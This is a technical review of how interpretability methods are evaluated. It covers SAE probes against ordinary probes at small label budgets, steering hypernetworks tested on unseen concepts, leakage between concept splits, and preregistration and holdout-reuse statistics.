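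For each dataset, the researchers fine-tuned ESM2, a language model for proteins, on natural relatives of the protein. They then trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on the model's activations, averaged each latent over all positions in the sequence, and fitted a linear regression with an L2 penalty to these averages. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of regression to the model's averaged activations (which biologists call embeddings) and to its output scores. Unlike the SAE probes in the other studies, the SAE regression used every latent, so it needed no labels to select latents.

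They measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Their tables for randomly chosen training and test sequences give these averages over the six datasets:

| Labeled sequences | 8 | 24 | 96 | 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.287 | 0.417 | 0.585 | 0.668 |
| Embeddings | 0.265 | 0.387 | 0.553 | 0.662 |
| Output scores | 0.188 | 0.310 | 0.442 | 0.547 |

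This is roughly the pattern we would expect if the SAE really reduces the number of labels needed. The SAE leads by about 0.03 at 24 and 96 labels, and the gap has nearly closed by 384. Interpolation on a log scale suggests that the embeddings would need about 31 labels to match the SAE's result with 24, and about 144 to match its result with 96.

But two thirds of the lead at 24 labels comes from one protein, the green fluorescent protein, and without that protein the embeddings would be slightly ahead at 384 labels. Even on the fluorescent protein, the output scores did better than the SAE at 8 and 24 labels. With 8 labels, the SAE's standard deviation across runs was also between 0.15 and 0.19 on every dataset, several times its average lead.

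Tsui and colleagues also tried four harder tests, such as training on proteins with one or two mutations and predicting the effect of more. They report that the SAE beat both alternatives in 58% of cases across all five tests and four budgets. They report 67% for the random split, which matches their table only if three ties, at two decimal places, count as wins. When every training example was worse than the natural protein, none of the methods was much use for predicting which variants would outperform it.

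The choice of penalty is another weak point. In most of the tests, the researchers chose it using a held-out 10% of the labels, which is about one sequence at the smallest budget and two at the next. The penalty at those budgets was therefore close to a guess, and a poor guess could hurt one method more than the other. It is also unclear from the paper whether the embeddings in the comparison came from the fine-tuned model. If they came from the original, some of the benefit attributed to the SAE may be due to fine-tuning.

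Tsui and colleagues also used the same 24 labels to design new proteins. They changed the most predictive latents and generated new sequences with the model, which produced the best variant for five of the six datasets. For the alternatives, they used a different search method that made small changes to a sequence and kept those that the regression scored higher. That search may have been a weak baseline, since its best design scored below the best random one on the only dataset with laboratory measurements for every possible design. On that dataset, the best of 50 SAE designs scored 3.89, the best of 50 random designs scored 3.61, and the best design from either alternative scored 1.69.

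### Newer SAE designs

All four studies used SAEs from 2025 or earlier, and later designs might do better. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. In October 2026, *Shaped SAEs* reported clear gains over earlier SAEs on SAEBench, a standard set of tests, but only marginal gains on the 113 tasks.

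*SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations with known features, so every label is correct. The best SAE detected those features with an F1 score of about 0.88, while logistic regression reached 0.974. This suggests that messy labels don't explain why SAEs do worse than logistic regression. But the regression was trained on two million labeled activations, so the result doesn't show how the two methods compare on small label budgets.

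*Qwen-Scope* varies the number of labels used to build a toxicity detector, which flags a text if any of a few selected latents is active. Choosing those latents with a tenth of the labeled data keeps about 99% of the detector's performance, though a tenth is still about 200 toxic examples per language. An ordinary probe might lose just as little with that many examples, but neither this experiment nor the label-budget curve in *Beyond Token Scale* includes one.

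### Why the results differ

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns against explaining such disagreements by a single cause, because the studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Tokens used by the SAE probe | Tokens used by the ordinary probe | Data for training the SAE | Result for the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Last | Last | General text | No average gain |
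| Tillman and Mossing | All, by maximum | Last | General text, then chats | Ahead on three of four tasks |
| Tyagi and Heimersheim | Four versions | The same four, plus learned weights | General-purpose SAEs | No figures for the gap |
| Tsui and colleagues | All, by average | All, by average | Relatives of the protein | Small average lead |

Which tokens each probe can use probably matters most. When both probes use only the last token, the SAE latents contain no information that the activation lacks. But the SAE probe has extra information if it can use the whole text and the ordinary probe can't, as in Tillman and Mossing's main comparison. Their movie-review results fit this explanation, since the SAE's advantage disappeared on the one task where the earlier tokens seemed to be of little use.

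The protein study appears to avoid this problem by averaging over all positions for both methods, but the order of the steps still favors the SAE. Take a latent that equals the activation when it is positive and zero otherwise. If a sequence has activations of 1 and −1 at two positions, the average activation is 0, the same as for a sequence with 0 at both. The latent's average is 0.5 for the first sequence and 0 for the second. Averaged latents can therefore keep information that averaged activations lose:

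$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sigma(w \cdot x_t + b) \;\neq\; \sigma\!\left(w \cdot \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} x_t + b\right) \quad \text{in general}$$

Here $L$ is the number of positions and $x_t$ is the activation at position $t$. Other nonlinear steps before the averaging could also preserve such information, even if they were unrelated to interpretable concepts. A fair baseline for the SAE would therefore also need a nonlinear step before the averaging.

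Tillman and Mossing tried max-pooling the raw activations and found little or no benefit. But taking the highest value of each coordinate makes sense only if the coordinates are individually meaningful, and in raw activations they usually aren't. Kantamneni and colleagues found that pooling helped their SAE probes too, although much of the advantage disappeared once the ordinary probe could learn which tokens to use.

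The number of ordinary methods seems less important. Kantamneni and colleagues used five, but logistic regression was most often the best of them, and on its own it beat the SAE probes on average.

SAEs don't seem to have a general advantage on proteins either. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) examines a model that predicts protein structure, using labels for local shapes such as helices and strands. An ordinary probe reached an F1 score of 0.85 for helices and 0.82 for strands, compared with 0.73 and 0.51 for the best single latent. A probe on all the latents recovered about 97% of the ordinary probe's score in the main part of the network. No single latent held all the information, so the protein study described above may have benefited from using every latent.

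Tsui and colleagues believe that the remaining candidate, relevant training data, matters a great deal, because correlations were high for the three proteins with more than 25,000 known relatives. But the embeddings also did well on those proteins. With 24 labels, the SAE led the embeddings by 0.02, 0.01 and zero on these three, compared with 0.12 on the fluorescent protein, which had only 396 relatives, and 0.05 on a dataset with 44 relatives. These results aren't evidence that more relevant data gives the SAE a larger advantage, but six datasets are too few to rule it out. A direct test would be to train one SAE on relatives of the protein and another on unrelated proteins, then compare their label-budget curves on the same sequences.

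## Testing on concepts the method has never seen

The experiments in the previous section fitted a new probe to every concept, so they measured sample efficiency but not generality. To test generality, evaluators have to withhold whole concepts until a method is finished. Many benchmarks withhold only examples, and a method can pass these without working on new concepts.

### New examples or new concepts

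A method is tested on a new concept if, for example, it has learned from spam, sarcasm and legal language and must then detect mentions of bridges. This differs from training a spam detector on some emails and testing it on others, where only the emails are new.

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that withholds examples for testing. It covers 23 attributes of five kinds of entity, such as the continent of a city or the birth year of a Nobel laureate. A method has to find the part of an activation that stores one attribute separately from the others. To check a candidate for "continent", the evaluator runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces that part of the activation with its value from a text about Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia", but after the same swap it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score averages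 how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same.

RAVEL withholds either a quarter of the entities or a quarter of the prompt templates for the final test. For the entity split, Huang and colleagues trained even their SAEs only on sentences that mention training entities. But the attributes are the same in training and testing. RAVEL can therefore test whether a direction for "continent" found with Paris also works for Lima, but not whether a method can find an attribute that was absent from training.

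Testing on unseen concepts matters little for a method that starts from scratch on each attribute. It matters more for HyperDAS, a hypernetwork that takes a description such as "the country of a city" and picks out the tokens and directions that store that attribute. In principle, it could accept any description. But Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, trained and tested it on the same attributes with different prompts, and all 928 Nobel laureates appear in both the training and test sets. HyperDAS scored 84.7 on average, compared with 76.0 for the best earlier method, and a single network trained on all five kinds of entity scored 80.7. These results show that one network can handle many attributes, but not how well it would handle a new one.

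Withholding attributes would be possible, but many are related. A city's country determines its continent, and HyperDAS used very similar directions for latitude and longitude. Withholding a whole kind of entity would be safer, but there are only five kinds.

Even a test on unseen concepts might miss some failures. An early version of HyperDAS learned to do nothing whenever the prompt asked about an attribute other than the one in the description. This left the other attributes unchanged, as the score requires, without separating them from the target. Sun and colleagues noticed the shortcut and hid the relevant words from the hypernetwork. Testing on new attributes would probably not have exposed this shortcut, because comparing the prompt with the description works for any attribute.

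### An error with two levels

Withholding concepts makes sense only if the training concepts have something to teach about the new ones. Jonathan Baxter gave this idea a formal statement in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000). He treats each concept as a probability distribution $P$ over labeled examples, and assumes that the concepts themselves are random draws from a further distribution $Q$. The learner uses its training concepts to choose a hypothesis class $H$, such as all the probes one can build on a particular dictionary. The error of the class is the error of its best member, averaged over concepts:

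$$\text{er}_Q(H) = \mathbb{E}_{P \sim Q}\Big[\inf_{h \in H} \text{er}_P(h)\Big]$$

Baxter proves that a class that works well on enough training concepts will probably work well on new concepts from the same $Q$. He also shows how concepts can share the cost of learning. Suppose the class consists of linear classifiers on $k$ learned features, and the network that computes the features has $W$ weights. With $n$ training concepts, the number of labels needed for each grows roughly in proportion to

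$$k + \frac{W}{n}$$

This expression has the same form as the number of labels needed per concept in the discussion of label budgets. With 16 features and a million weights, it equals about a million for a single concept and 116 per concept for 10,000 concepts. Like the VC bounds, the result assumes the worst case. It also requires a number of training concepts that grows with $W$, far more than any of the systems described below had.

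Baxter's error refers to the best classifier in the class, as if the new concept had unlimited labels. For a test with a label cap, we can use the classifier that the method actually returns. If $A$ is the method and $D_m$ is a random set of $m$ labeled examples, the error is

$$\mathbb{E}_{P \sim Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{D_m \sim P}\big[\text{er}_P(A(D_m))\big]$$

The inner average is over draws of labeled examples, as in a label-budget curve, and the outer average is over concepts. Evaluators can set $m$ to a small number such as 8, or set it to zero and supply a written description. They can also supply neither labels nor a description, in which case the method's output must be final before anyone names the concept. An SAE's dictionary meets that condition, although choosing a latent from it still takes labels or a description.

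### How many concepts a test needs

The outer average limits how precise a test can be. Let $\sigma_b$ be the standard deviation of a method's true score from one concept to another, and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation between test examples of the same concept. With $C$ concepts and $r$ test examples of each, the standard error of the average score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{C} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{C\,r}}$$

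More test examples shrink only the second term. If $\sigma_b$ is 0.15, the standard error is at least 0.047 with 10 concepts, 0.015 with 100 and 0.007 with 500, however many examples each concept has.

*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures needed to check this on a real method. It tested the method on 100 concepts with 10 prompts each. The concept averages had a standard deviation of 0.241, so the standard error of the overall average was 0.024. The figures imply that unlimited prompts per concept would have reduced this only to about 0.020, while 1,000 concepts with one prompt each would have reduced it to about 0.016 with the same number of model outputs as the original test.

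Testing both methods on the same concepts makes the comparison more precise, as does using the same draws of labeled examples. When Jin and colleagues compared two versions of their method on the same concepts, the standard error of the difference was about 0.021. It would have been 0.034 if each version had been tested on a separate set of concepts. With only ten shared concepts, it would have been about 0.066, larger than many of the differences that papers report.

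### HyperSteer

Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HYPERSTEER*, trained a hypernetwork to steer Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B toward about 16,000 AxBench concepts. To steer toward a concept, it works like this:

1. The hypernetwork, a copy of the steered model without its last few layers, reads a description such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax".
2. At each of its layers, it also reads the activations that the steered model computes for the user's prompt.
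3. A small final network turns the result into a vector.
4. The steered model adds this vector to its activations at layer 20 and writes its answer.

Training adjusts the hypernetwork to make the steered model more likely to produce example answers that contain the concept, using 72 examples per concept.

The test uses two lists of 500 concepts. HyperSteer's training included one list but not the other. AxBench gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contains the concept, follows the instruction and is fluent. The score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero.

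| Method | 2B, seen concepts | 2B, unseen | 9B, seen | 9B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| LoReFT, trained on each concept | 0.722 | – | 0.777 | – |
| ReFT-r1, trained on each concept | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
| SAE latent | 0.151 | – | 0.191 | – |

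LoReFT is a fine-tuning method that learns to edit activations at several layers. Prompting involves no training on either list, so its "seen" and "unseen" labels only show which list a concept came from.

HyperSteer's narrow lead over prompting on the AxBench leaderboard comes from concepts it had trained on. On held-out concepts, it averages 0.771, compared with 0.927 for prompting.

Sun and colleagues emphasize a different comparison. HyperSteer scores higher on concepts it has never seen than ReFT-r1 does on concepts for which it has had labeled examples, by 0.10 on the smaller model and 0.30 on the larger. This is impressive, though the two scores come from different lists of concepts. Prompting scores higher on the unseen list by 0.031 on the smaller model and 0.016 on the larger, so that list may be slightly easier, but not by enough to explain HyperSteer's advantage.

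A more serious problem is that HyperSteer can adapt its vector to each prompt, while ReFT-r1 learns one direction per concept. The version of HyperSteer that reads only the concept description is a closer match because it also uses one vector per concept. On the smaller model, this version scores 0.512 on seen concepts, compared with 0.509 for ReFT-r1, but falls to 0.373 on unseen concepts, well below ReFT-r1. On the larger model, it about matches ReFT-r1 even on unseen concepts, at 0.633 to 0.630. Much of HyperSteer's advantage over ReFT-r1 therefore comes from adapting the vector to each prompt. A method that did this and also learned from labeled examples of each concept might well do better than either.

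As the number of training concepts grew from 10 to 16,000, performance on unseen concepts rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of that number. The paper's comparisons between hypernetwork designs are less reliable because they use only ten test concepts. For example, starting from the language model's weights instead of random ones raised the score on unseen concepts from 0.582 to 0.623. The spread in Jin and colleagues' results suggests that a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

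### FLAS

Jin and colleagues' own method, called FLAS, dates from May 2026. Like HyperSteer, it needs only a description of a new concept. But instead of adding one vector to all the activations, it moves each token's activation in several small steps and recomputes the direction before each one. If $h_k$ is the activation after $k$ steps and $c$ is the description, then

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{T}{N}\,v_\theta\!\left(h_k, \tfrac{kT}{N}, c\right)$$

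Here $v_\theta$ is a small trained network, $N$ is the number of steps, and $T$ sets the steering strength. The standard version takes three steps. It has 98 million trained weights for the smaller Gemma model, compared with HyperSteer's 2.6 billion.

Jin and colleagues withheld 500 randomly chosen AxBench concepts before training and used 100 of them for their main results. On the smaller model, FLAS scored 1.015 (95% confidence interval 0.968 to 1.060). A later run on all 500 gave 1.003 (0.984 to 1.022). Both scores are far above prompting's 0.762 and HyperSteer's 0.608. FLAS also used the same strength for every concept, although AxBench lets methods tune it for each one.

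Removing the connection through which FLAS reads the description cut its score to 0.109, so FLAS was using the description and not just pushing every answer in some generally useful direction. With one step instead of three, it scored 0.837. Some of FLAS's lead over HyperSteer therefore probably comes from a better way of steering rather than from having learned more about how concepts relate to each other.

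The result on the larger model is much less certain. FLAS scored 1.113 and prompting 1.091, from which Jin and colleagues conclude that FLAS consistently outperforms prompting. But if scores vary between concepts as much as they do on the smaller model, the standard error for FLAS alone is about 0.024, larger than the 0.022 difference. The prompting score also comes from the HyperSteer paper, which used a different list of concepts. Running both methods on the same concepts would be a better test. If the differences between their scores varied as much as those between versions of FLAS, about 350 concepts would be needed to distinguish 0.022 from zero, and Jin and colleagues had already set aside 500.

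### MetaSteer

*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, September 2026) takes a simpler approach that doesn't use a hypernetwork. It places the concept's description in the user's message, below the instruction, and fine-tunes the model with LoRA to act on it. The training uses pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without, and makes the answer with the concept more likely.

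The researchers randomly assigned 75% of the concepts to training, 10% to validation and 15% to testing. For the Qwen and Llama models, this gave 15,771 training concepts and 3,155 test concepts. They fixed all settings beforehand and evaluated only the final version of each model. On AxBench, MetaSteer outscored prompting for all six models they tried. It scored 1.51 against 1.05 for prompting on Gemma-2-2B, and 1.59 against 1.53 on Qwen3-4B.

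MetaSteer's score of 1.51 can't be compared directly with FLAS's 1.015. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each answer and then averages the results, but MetaSteer's published scores match a calculation that averages each rating across answers first and then takes the harmonic mean. If every answer were fluent and followed the instruction perfectly, but only half contained the concept, AxBench's method would give 1.0 and the other would give 1.5. This difference also explains, at least in part, why prompting scores 1.05 in the MetaSteer paper and 0.762 in the HyperSteer paper.

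MetaSteer is best understood as prompting plus fine-tuning. An ordinary chat model can already respond to a message that names a concept, and MetaSteer's training on thousands of other concepts makes the model respond more reliably. This is a form of generality, but it doesn't require an account of what happens inside the model.

### A comparison from October 2026

*Does Steering Break Your Model?*, the largest comparison of HyperSteer and FLAS so far, retrained both systems on 500 concepts and tested them on concepts from the same 500, so an independent test on new concepts would still be valuable. Both systems scored lower than prompting. On 50 of those concepts, with the larger Gemma model, prompting raised the AxBench-style score by 1.03 over the unsteered model, compared with 0.91 for HyperSteer and 0.85 for FLAS.

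This is consistent with the original FLAS results, in which Jin and colleagues also found that FLAS needed between about 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts to overtake prompting. The comparison shows that a method can generalize across concepts without being robust to new inputs. When the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, prompting kept 95% of its gain on the larger model, while HyperSteer kept 76% and FLAS kept 70%. On the smaller model, FLAS kept only 43%.

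Another of its experiments fits Baxter's idea that learning concepts together can reduce the number of examples each one needs. With 24 labeled examples per concept on the larger model, HyperSteer gained 0.71, compared with 0.23 for ReFT-r1 and 0.21 for difference-in-means, which both learn each concept separately. However, HyperSteer also had the descriptions, so learning concepts together may not be the only reason it gained more.

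### How a concept split leaks

Baxter's guarantee covers new concepts from the same distribution as the training concepts. A random split satisfies this condition, but many of the held-out concepts may be training concepts in slightly different words.

Two of the AxBench concepts that Jin and colleagues discuss are "numbers and their related formatting in data representation" and "numerical references or identifiers". Training on one is also substantial training for the other. If a random split withholds 500 of 16,000 concepts, a near-duplicate of a withheld concept has about a 97% chance of being in the training set. With MetaSteer's split the chance is 75%, and if a withheld concept has two near-duplicates, the chance that at least one is in the training set is 94%. Jafari and colleagues removed no duplicates. Their concept list for Qwen and Llama also combines latents from SAEs for two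 Gemma models, and the two sets of latents probably represent many of the same things.

FLAS scored almost the same on seen and unseen concepts with the smaller model (1.025 and 1.015). We can't tell from these scores alone whether it generalizes nearly perfectly or the unseen concepts were close to the seen ones.

Another problem, besides near-duplicates, is that all these concepts began as descriptions of SAE latents, most of them from the same family of SAEs. The descriptions therefore share a style, with many phrases like "references to" and "phrases indicating". More importantly, an SAE found a direction for each concept in some model's activations, so the list excludes concepts that have no such direction. A hypernetwork that does well on held-out latents may do worse on a concept that an email provider or a safety team would choose. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of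 the latent descriptions limits the quality of their concepts, and suggest collecting concepts from people instead.

Instructions can also leak from training into the test set. MetaSteer's own test set for Qwen and Llama pairs unseen concepts with 142 instructions that all appear in training. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge this and use other benchmarks to test new instructions.

Finally, each of the three papers uses its own list of unseen concepts. Jin and colleagues explain that AxBench has not released the list behind its held-out test, so they drew their own and published it. Without a common list, nobody can pair the scores of different systems concept by concept. This doesn't matter when the scores are as far apart as those of FLAS and HyperSteer on the smaller model, but it does when they differ by 0.022.

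### Splitting by meaning or source

To reduce leakage between near-duplicates, an evaluator can group the concepts by meaning and withhold whole groups:

1. Use a language model to convert every description into a vector, so that similar descriptions have similar vectors.
2. Put concepts whose vectors are close together into the same group.
3. Assign each group entirely to training or entirely to testing.
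4. For each test concept, record the distance to the nearest training concept.

Descriptions can be inaccurate, so the grouping is worth repeating with the average activations of example texts. The distances in the last step are useful even with an ordinary random split. If scores fall steadily as the distance grows, the average score mostly reflects how well the training list covers the test list. There is a hint of this in the FLAS results. Scores on unseen concepts had a standard deviation of 0.39 with about 1,900 training concepts and 0.24 with the full training list. A method that succeeds only near its training concepts would produce this pattern, but other explanations are possible.

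A simple baseline would also help. For each test concept, it would use the steering vector that ReFT-r1 learned for the training concept with the most similar description. If a hypernetwork does no better than this, it may be doing little more than looking up the most similar training concept.

Grouping does make the test less precise, because similar concepts tend to get similar scores. If each group contains $s$ concepts and the correlation between scores within a group is $\rho$, the variance of the average increases by a factor of

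$$1 + (s-1)\rho$$

If 500 test concepts fall into groups of ten, and scores within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average score is 3.7 times what it would be if the concepts were independent. The test is then only as precise as one with 135 unrelated concepts. Evaluators should report confidence intervals that account for the groups, since an interval that treats all 500 concepts as independent will be too narrow.

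Splitting by source is a stricter test. The method can be trained on descriptions of SAE latents and tested on concepts that people chose for other purposes, such as topic tags on a website or categories in a content policy. MetaSteer's additional benchmarks come close to this. One tests whether the model responds in a given language, and the other tests whether it expresses one of the "Big Five" personality traits. MetaSteer beat the best reference method on the language benchmark for all six models, by 0.7 to 9.9 points out of 100. On the personality benchmark, it won on three models and lost on three, and both methods scored above 4.9 out of 5. These results are better evidence of transfer than another sample of latents would be, but they cover few kinds of concept. Five traits are a very small sample, and chat models can already respond in a given language when asked.

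### Generality learned from labels

HyperSteer, FLAS and MetaSteer can all handle new concepts, as researchers hoped SAEs would, but they learned to do so from labels. HyperSteer's training set contains 72 examples for each of about 16,000 concepts, or roughly 1.15 million in total. After training, a new concept requires no labels of its own. HyperSteer must handle more than 8,000 new concepts before its training set averages fewer examples per new concept than AxBench's usual 144, though the whole set costs less than $160 at AxBench's prices.

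This arrangement could suit rare concepts especially well, because the million training examples can all be about common ones. An overseer with only three confirmed cases of misbehavior might describe the behavior and have a hypernetwork produce a probe from the description. Whether this would work depends on how closely the misbehavior resembles the training concepts. All three systems steer models rather than detect concepts, so a hypernetwork that produces probes would need to be tested separately.

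SAEs could be tested on unseen concepts too, although the published tables leave those scores blank, as they do for methods that need labels for each concept. An SAE never trains on concept labels, and every held-out concept from its own list is the description of one of its latents, so the scores of 0.151 and 0.191 in the table above are a reasonable guide to how the basic SAE method would do on the unseen list. HyperSteer scored 0.608 and 0.934 there. Even the improved SAE method mentioned earlier, at about 0.5 on the larger model, is well below HyperSteer's score on that model.

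A good score on held-out concepts is evidence that an interpretability method generalizes, but other kinds of methods can generalize this way too. To show that it offers something they don't, an interpretability method would have to beat both a supervised system trained on thousands of other concepts and a probe trained on the concept being tested.

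## Fixing the method before the test concepts are revealed

A concept held out of training can still influence a method's design. Jin and colleagues withheld their test concepts from FLAS's training but compared 15 versions of FLAS on the same 100 concepts they used for its main score. They don't seem to have simply reported the highest-scoring version, since two others scored higher than the standard one (1.044 and 1.020, against 1.015). Still, researchers who see test scores while they can change the design may fit it to those concepts. Freezing the method before revealing the concepts prevents this.

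### What to freeze

An evaluator should freeze the procedure that produces a detector, not the detector itself. In the notation of the previous section, the method $A$ stays fixed, while its output $A(D_m)$ can depend on the $m$ labeled examples that the protocol permits. For an SAE probe, the division looks like this:

| Component | Fixed in advance | May depend on the permitted labels |
|---|---|---|
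| Layer | One layer, or a short list of candidates | Which candidate does best in cross-validation |
| Dictionary | The trained SAE | Nothing |
| Choice of latents | The rule and the number of latents | Which latents the rule picks |
| Prompt templates | Exact wording, with a slot for the concept | Nothing, though the concept's description fills the slot |
| Tuning | Candidate settings, data splits and tie-breaks | The setting that wins |
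| Baselines | All of the above, for each baseline | Their fitted weights and settings |
| Scoring | Metric, test set size and treatment of failed runs | Nothing |

Baselines should be fixed before the test concepts are revealed, because a researcher who can still adjust them after seeing the results can make the method being tested look better by leaving them weak. Tie-breaking rules should be fixed too, because they decided many of Kantamneni and colleagues' choices at small label budgets.

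Freezing code is safer than freezing a written description. In the AxBench paper, for example, Wu and colleagues write in one section that they score a whole passage by taking the maximum of its token scores, and in another that they take the mean. Someone following the text could implement either and choose between them after seeing the results.

Ideally, someone other than the designers picks the concepts and runs the code, and the designers see nothing until the scores are final. This is harder if the method includes human judgment, such as reading descriptions of latents and picking a plausible one. The designers can then write instructions for that step and have someone else follow them.

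### Self-declared, preregistered and secret tests

The weakest form of this protocol is a self-declared split, in which the researchers divide the concepts themselves and promise not to use the test concepts during development. This can prevent accidental training on the test concepts, but outsiders can't check how many versions of the method the researchers tried on them.

Researchers who preregister a test publish the method, the comparison and the measure of success before they run it. To keep the code private at first, they can publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if they changed the code. Readers can later check whether the reported analysis is the planned one. But if the concepts are already public, the researchers may have tried the method on them before registering.

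In the strictest arrangement, a third party keeps the test concepts secret. Designers can't tune a method to concepts they have never seen, but they can still submit many methods and publicize only the best result. A preregistered plan makes that harder, so secrecy and preregistration work best together.

### Reporting the best of ten

Suppose a team has ten equally good versions of a method and measures each with a standard error of 0.02. If it reports only the highest score, the result will be too high on average, because the team has selected for luck. The largest of ten independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the center. If $a$ is the true score of every version and $\hat a_i$ is the measured score of version $i$, then

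$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_{10})\big] - a \approx 1.54 \times 0.02 \approx 0.031$$

The excess grows slowly with the number of versions:

| Versions tried | Expected excess in standard errors | Excess if the standard error is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.031 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.050 |

The excess is smaller if the team tests every version on the same concepts, because an easy set raises all the scores together. For ten versions, the excess is then $1.54/\sqrt{2}$ times the standard error of the difference between two versions. That standard error was 0.021 for two versions of FLAS, which gives an excess of about 0.023. FLAS's lead over prompting on the larger Gemma model is about the same size, although nothing suggests that the lead arose this way.

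If the versions do differ, it makes sense to choose the one with the highest score, but that score is still inflated. Suppose the true scores also vary with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the errors are independent. The highest measured score will then be about 0.044 above the average version's true score, and only half of that gap will be a real advantage. Retesting the chosen version on new concepts removes the inflation.

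Some companies have been able to select scores in this way on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by visitors' votes between two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, report that the site let some companies test several models privately and publish only the scores they liked. The researchers counted 27 private models from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4. To see how much scores could differ by chance, they submitted two identical copies of a model from Cohere, where many of them work. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

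The margins of error on those two scores were about 21 points. If these margins are for 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and a company choosing the best of 27 equally good models would gain about 22 points on average. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site permanently publish every score and limit the number of private models, for example to three at a time per company. The same rules would suit a secret list of concepts.

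### How repeated submissions wear out a secret test

Keeping every score public would not solve another problem. A team can learn from each score and use it to design the next submission.

Suppose a team considers 20 changes to its method, none of which makes any difference on concepts in general. On the particular concepts in the secret test, each change raises or lowers the score slightly, with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the team tries each change separately and reports the best result, it gains about 0.019 by luck. If it instead keeps every change that helped, and the effects add up, it gains an average of 0.004 per change considered, or 0.08 in total. In both cases the team has fitted its method to the secret concepts without seeing them.

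In a simulation, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how far this can go. They generated 10,000 columns of random numbers and assigned labels by chance, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. The imaginary analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples (examples reserved for testing) and did the following:

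1. Measure how each column correlates with the label in the training set and in the holdout set.
2. Keep the columns whose correlations have the same sign in both sets and are at least 0.01, one standard deviation, in size.
3. Build a classifier that adds up the 500 kept columns with the largest training correlations, reversing the sign of those that correlate negatively.
4. Test the classifier on the same holdout set.

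The holdout set gave an accuracy of over 63%, but the true accuracy was 50%. We can roughly reproduce the 63% by hand. By chance, about 500 columns pass the second step, and their holdout correlations average about 0.015 in absolute value. Each column contributes almost nothing, but the selection makes their errors all go in the same direction, so they add up. The sum of 500 such columns has a signal of 7.6 against noise of $\sqrt{500} \approx 22.4$, which gives an expected accuracy of $\Phi(7.6/22.4) \approx 63\%$.

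Dwork and colleagues propose Thresholdout, a way to reuse a hidden test set safely. It compares a method's average score on the training data with its average on the test set. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they agree. If they are far apart, the analyst receives the test score with random noise added, which uses up part of a limited budget. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false discovery.

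A similar system could protect a list of secret concepts, with public development concepts in place of the training data. But the simulation treated scores as close if they differed by less than about 0.04, so the reported accuracy could be off by that much, and many of the gaps between steering methods are smaller. The guarantees also depend on the size of the hidden set, which in a test of generality is the number of concepts and may be only 100 or 500.

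A simpler approach is to give less feedback. Dwork and colleagues prove a bound on the risk of a misleadingly high score that depends on how many different sequences of answers the analyst could receive. With ten submissions that each get only a pass or a fail, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible sequences. If any method chosen without feedback has a one-in-a-million chance of a misleadingly high score, the last method in such a series has at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance. If each answer is a score with three decimal places, there are about $10^{30}$ sequences, and the bound offers no protection.

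### The SAE probing sprint

The 113-task study described earlier began as a two-week research sprint whose conclusion was more favorable to SAE probes. In their first post, Subhash and Josh compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods on over 60 datasets, using 2 to 1,024 training labels and 300 test examples. They tried SAEs of several sizes and kept the one that beat the ordinary methods most often on the test sets. It had a million latents, about 193 of them active at a time. Probes using this SAE won 27% of comparisons, and 35% of those with fewer than 34 labels. They concluded that SAE probes were worth having alongside ordinary ones.

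Subhash and Josh later added a note to the post withdrawing that conclusion and calling SAE probes "not a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit". A frozen protocol would not have allowed their choice of SAE, but that choice was probably not the main cause of the original result. They made it once for all the datasets and budgets together, so much of the luck should have averaged out.

They also favored the baselines by comparing against whichever ordinary method had the highest test score each time, which they described as a way to "cheat" on the baselines' behalf. If the five methods were equally good and their errors independent, this would have raised the baseline score by 1.16 standard errors on average. The real advantage was smaller, because the methods shared their data and logistic regression was usually the best.

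The later study can't isolate the effect of selection either, because Kantamneni and colleagues also used test scores to decide which SAEs to include, added more datasets, and replaced the win rate with their "quiver of arrows" measure. To isolate it, someone would have to repeat the first comparison, choosing the SAE and the baselines without the test data and changing nothing else.

The change of measure may matter more than the choice of SAE. With a 27% win rate, someone with a new task doesn't know in advance whether it is one of the 27%. Some wins will also be due to chance, since six equally good methods with independent errors would each come first in about 17% of comparisons. The later measure requires choosing a probe without seeing the test results, as anyone using these probes in practice must.

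### Steering strength for each concept

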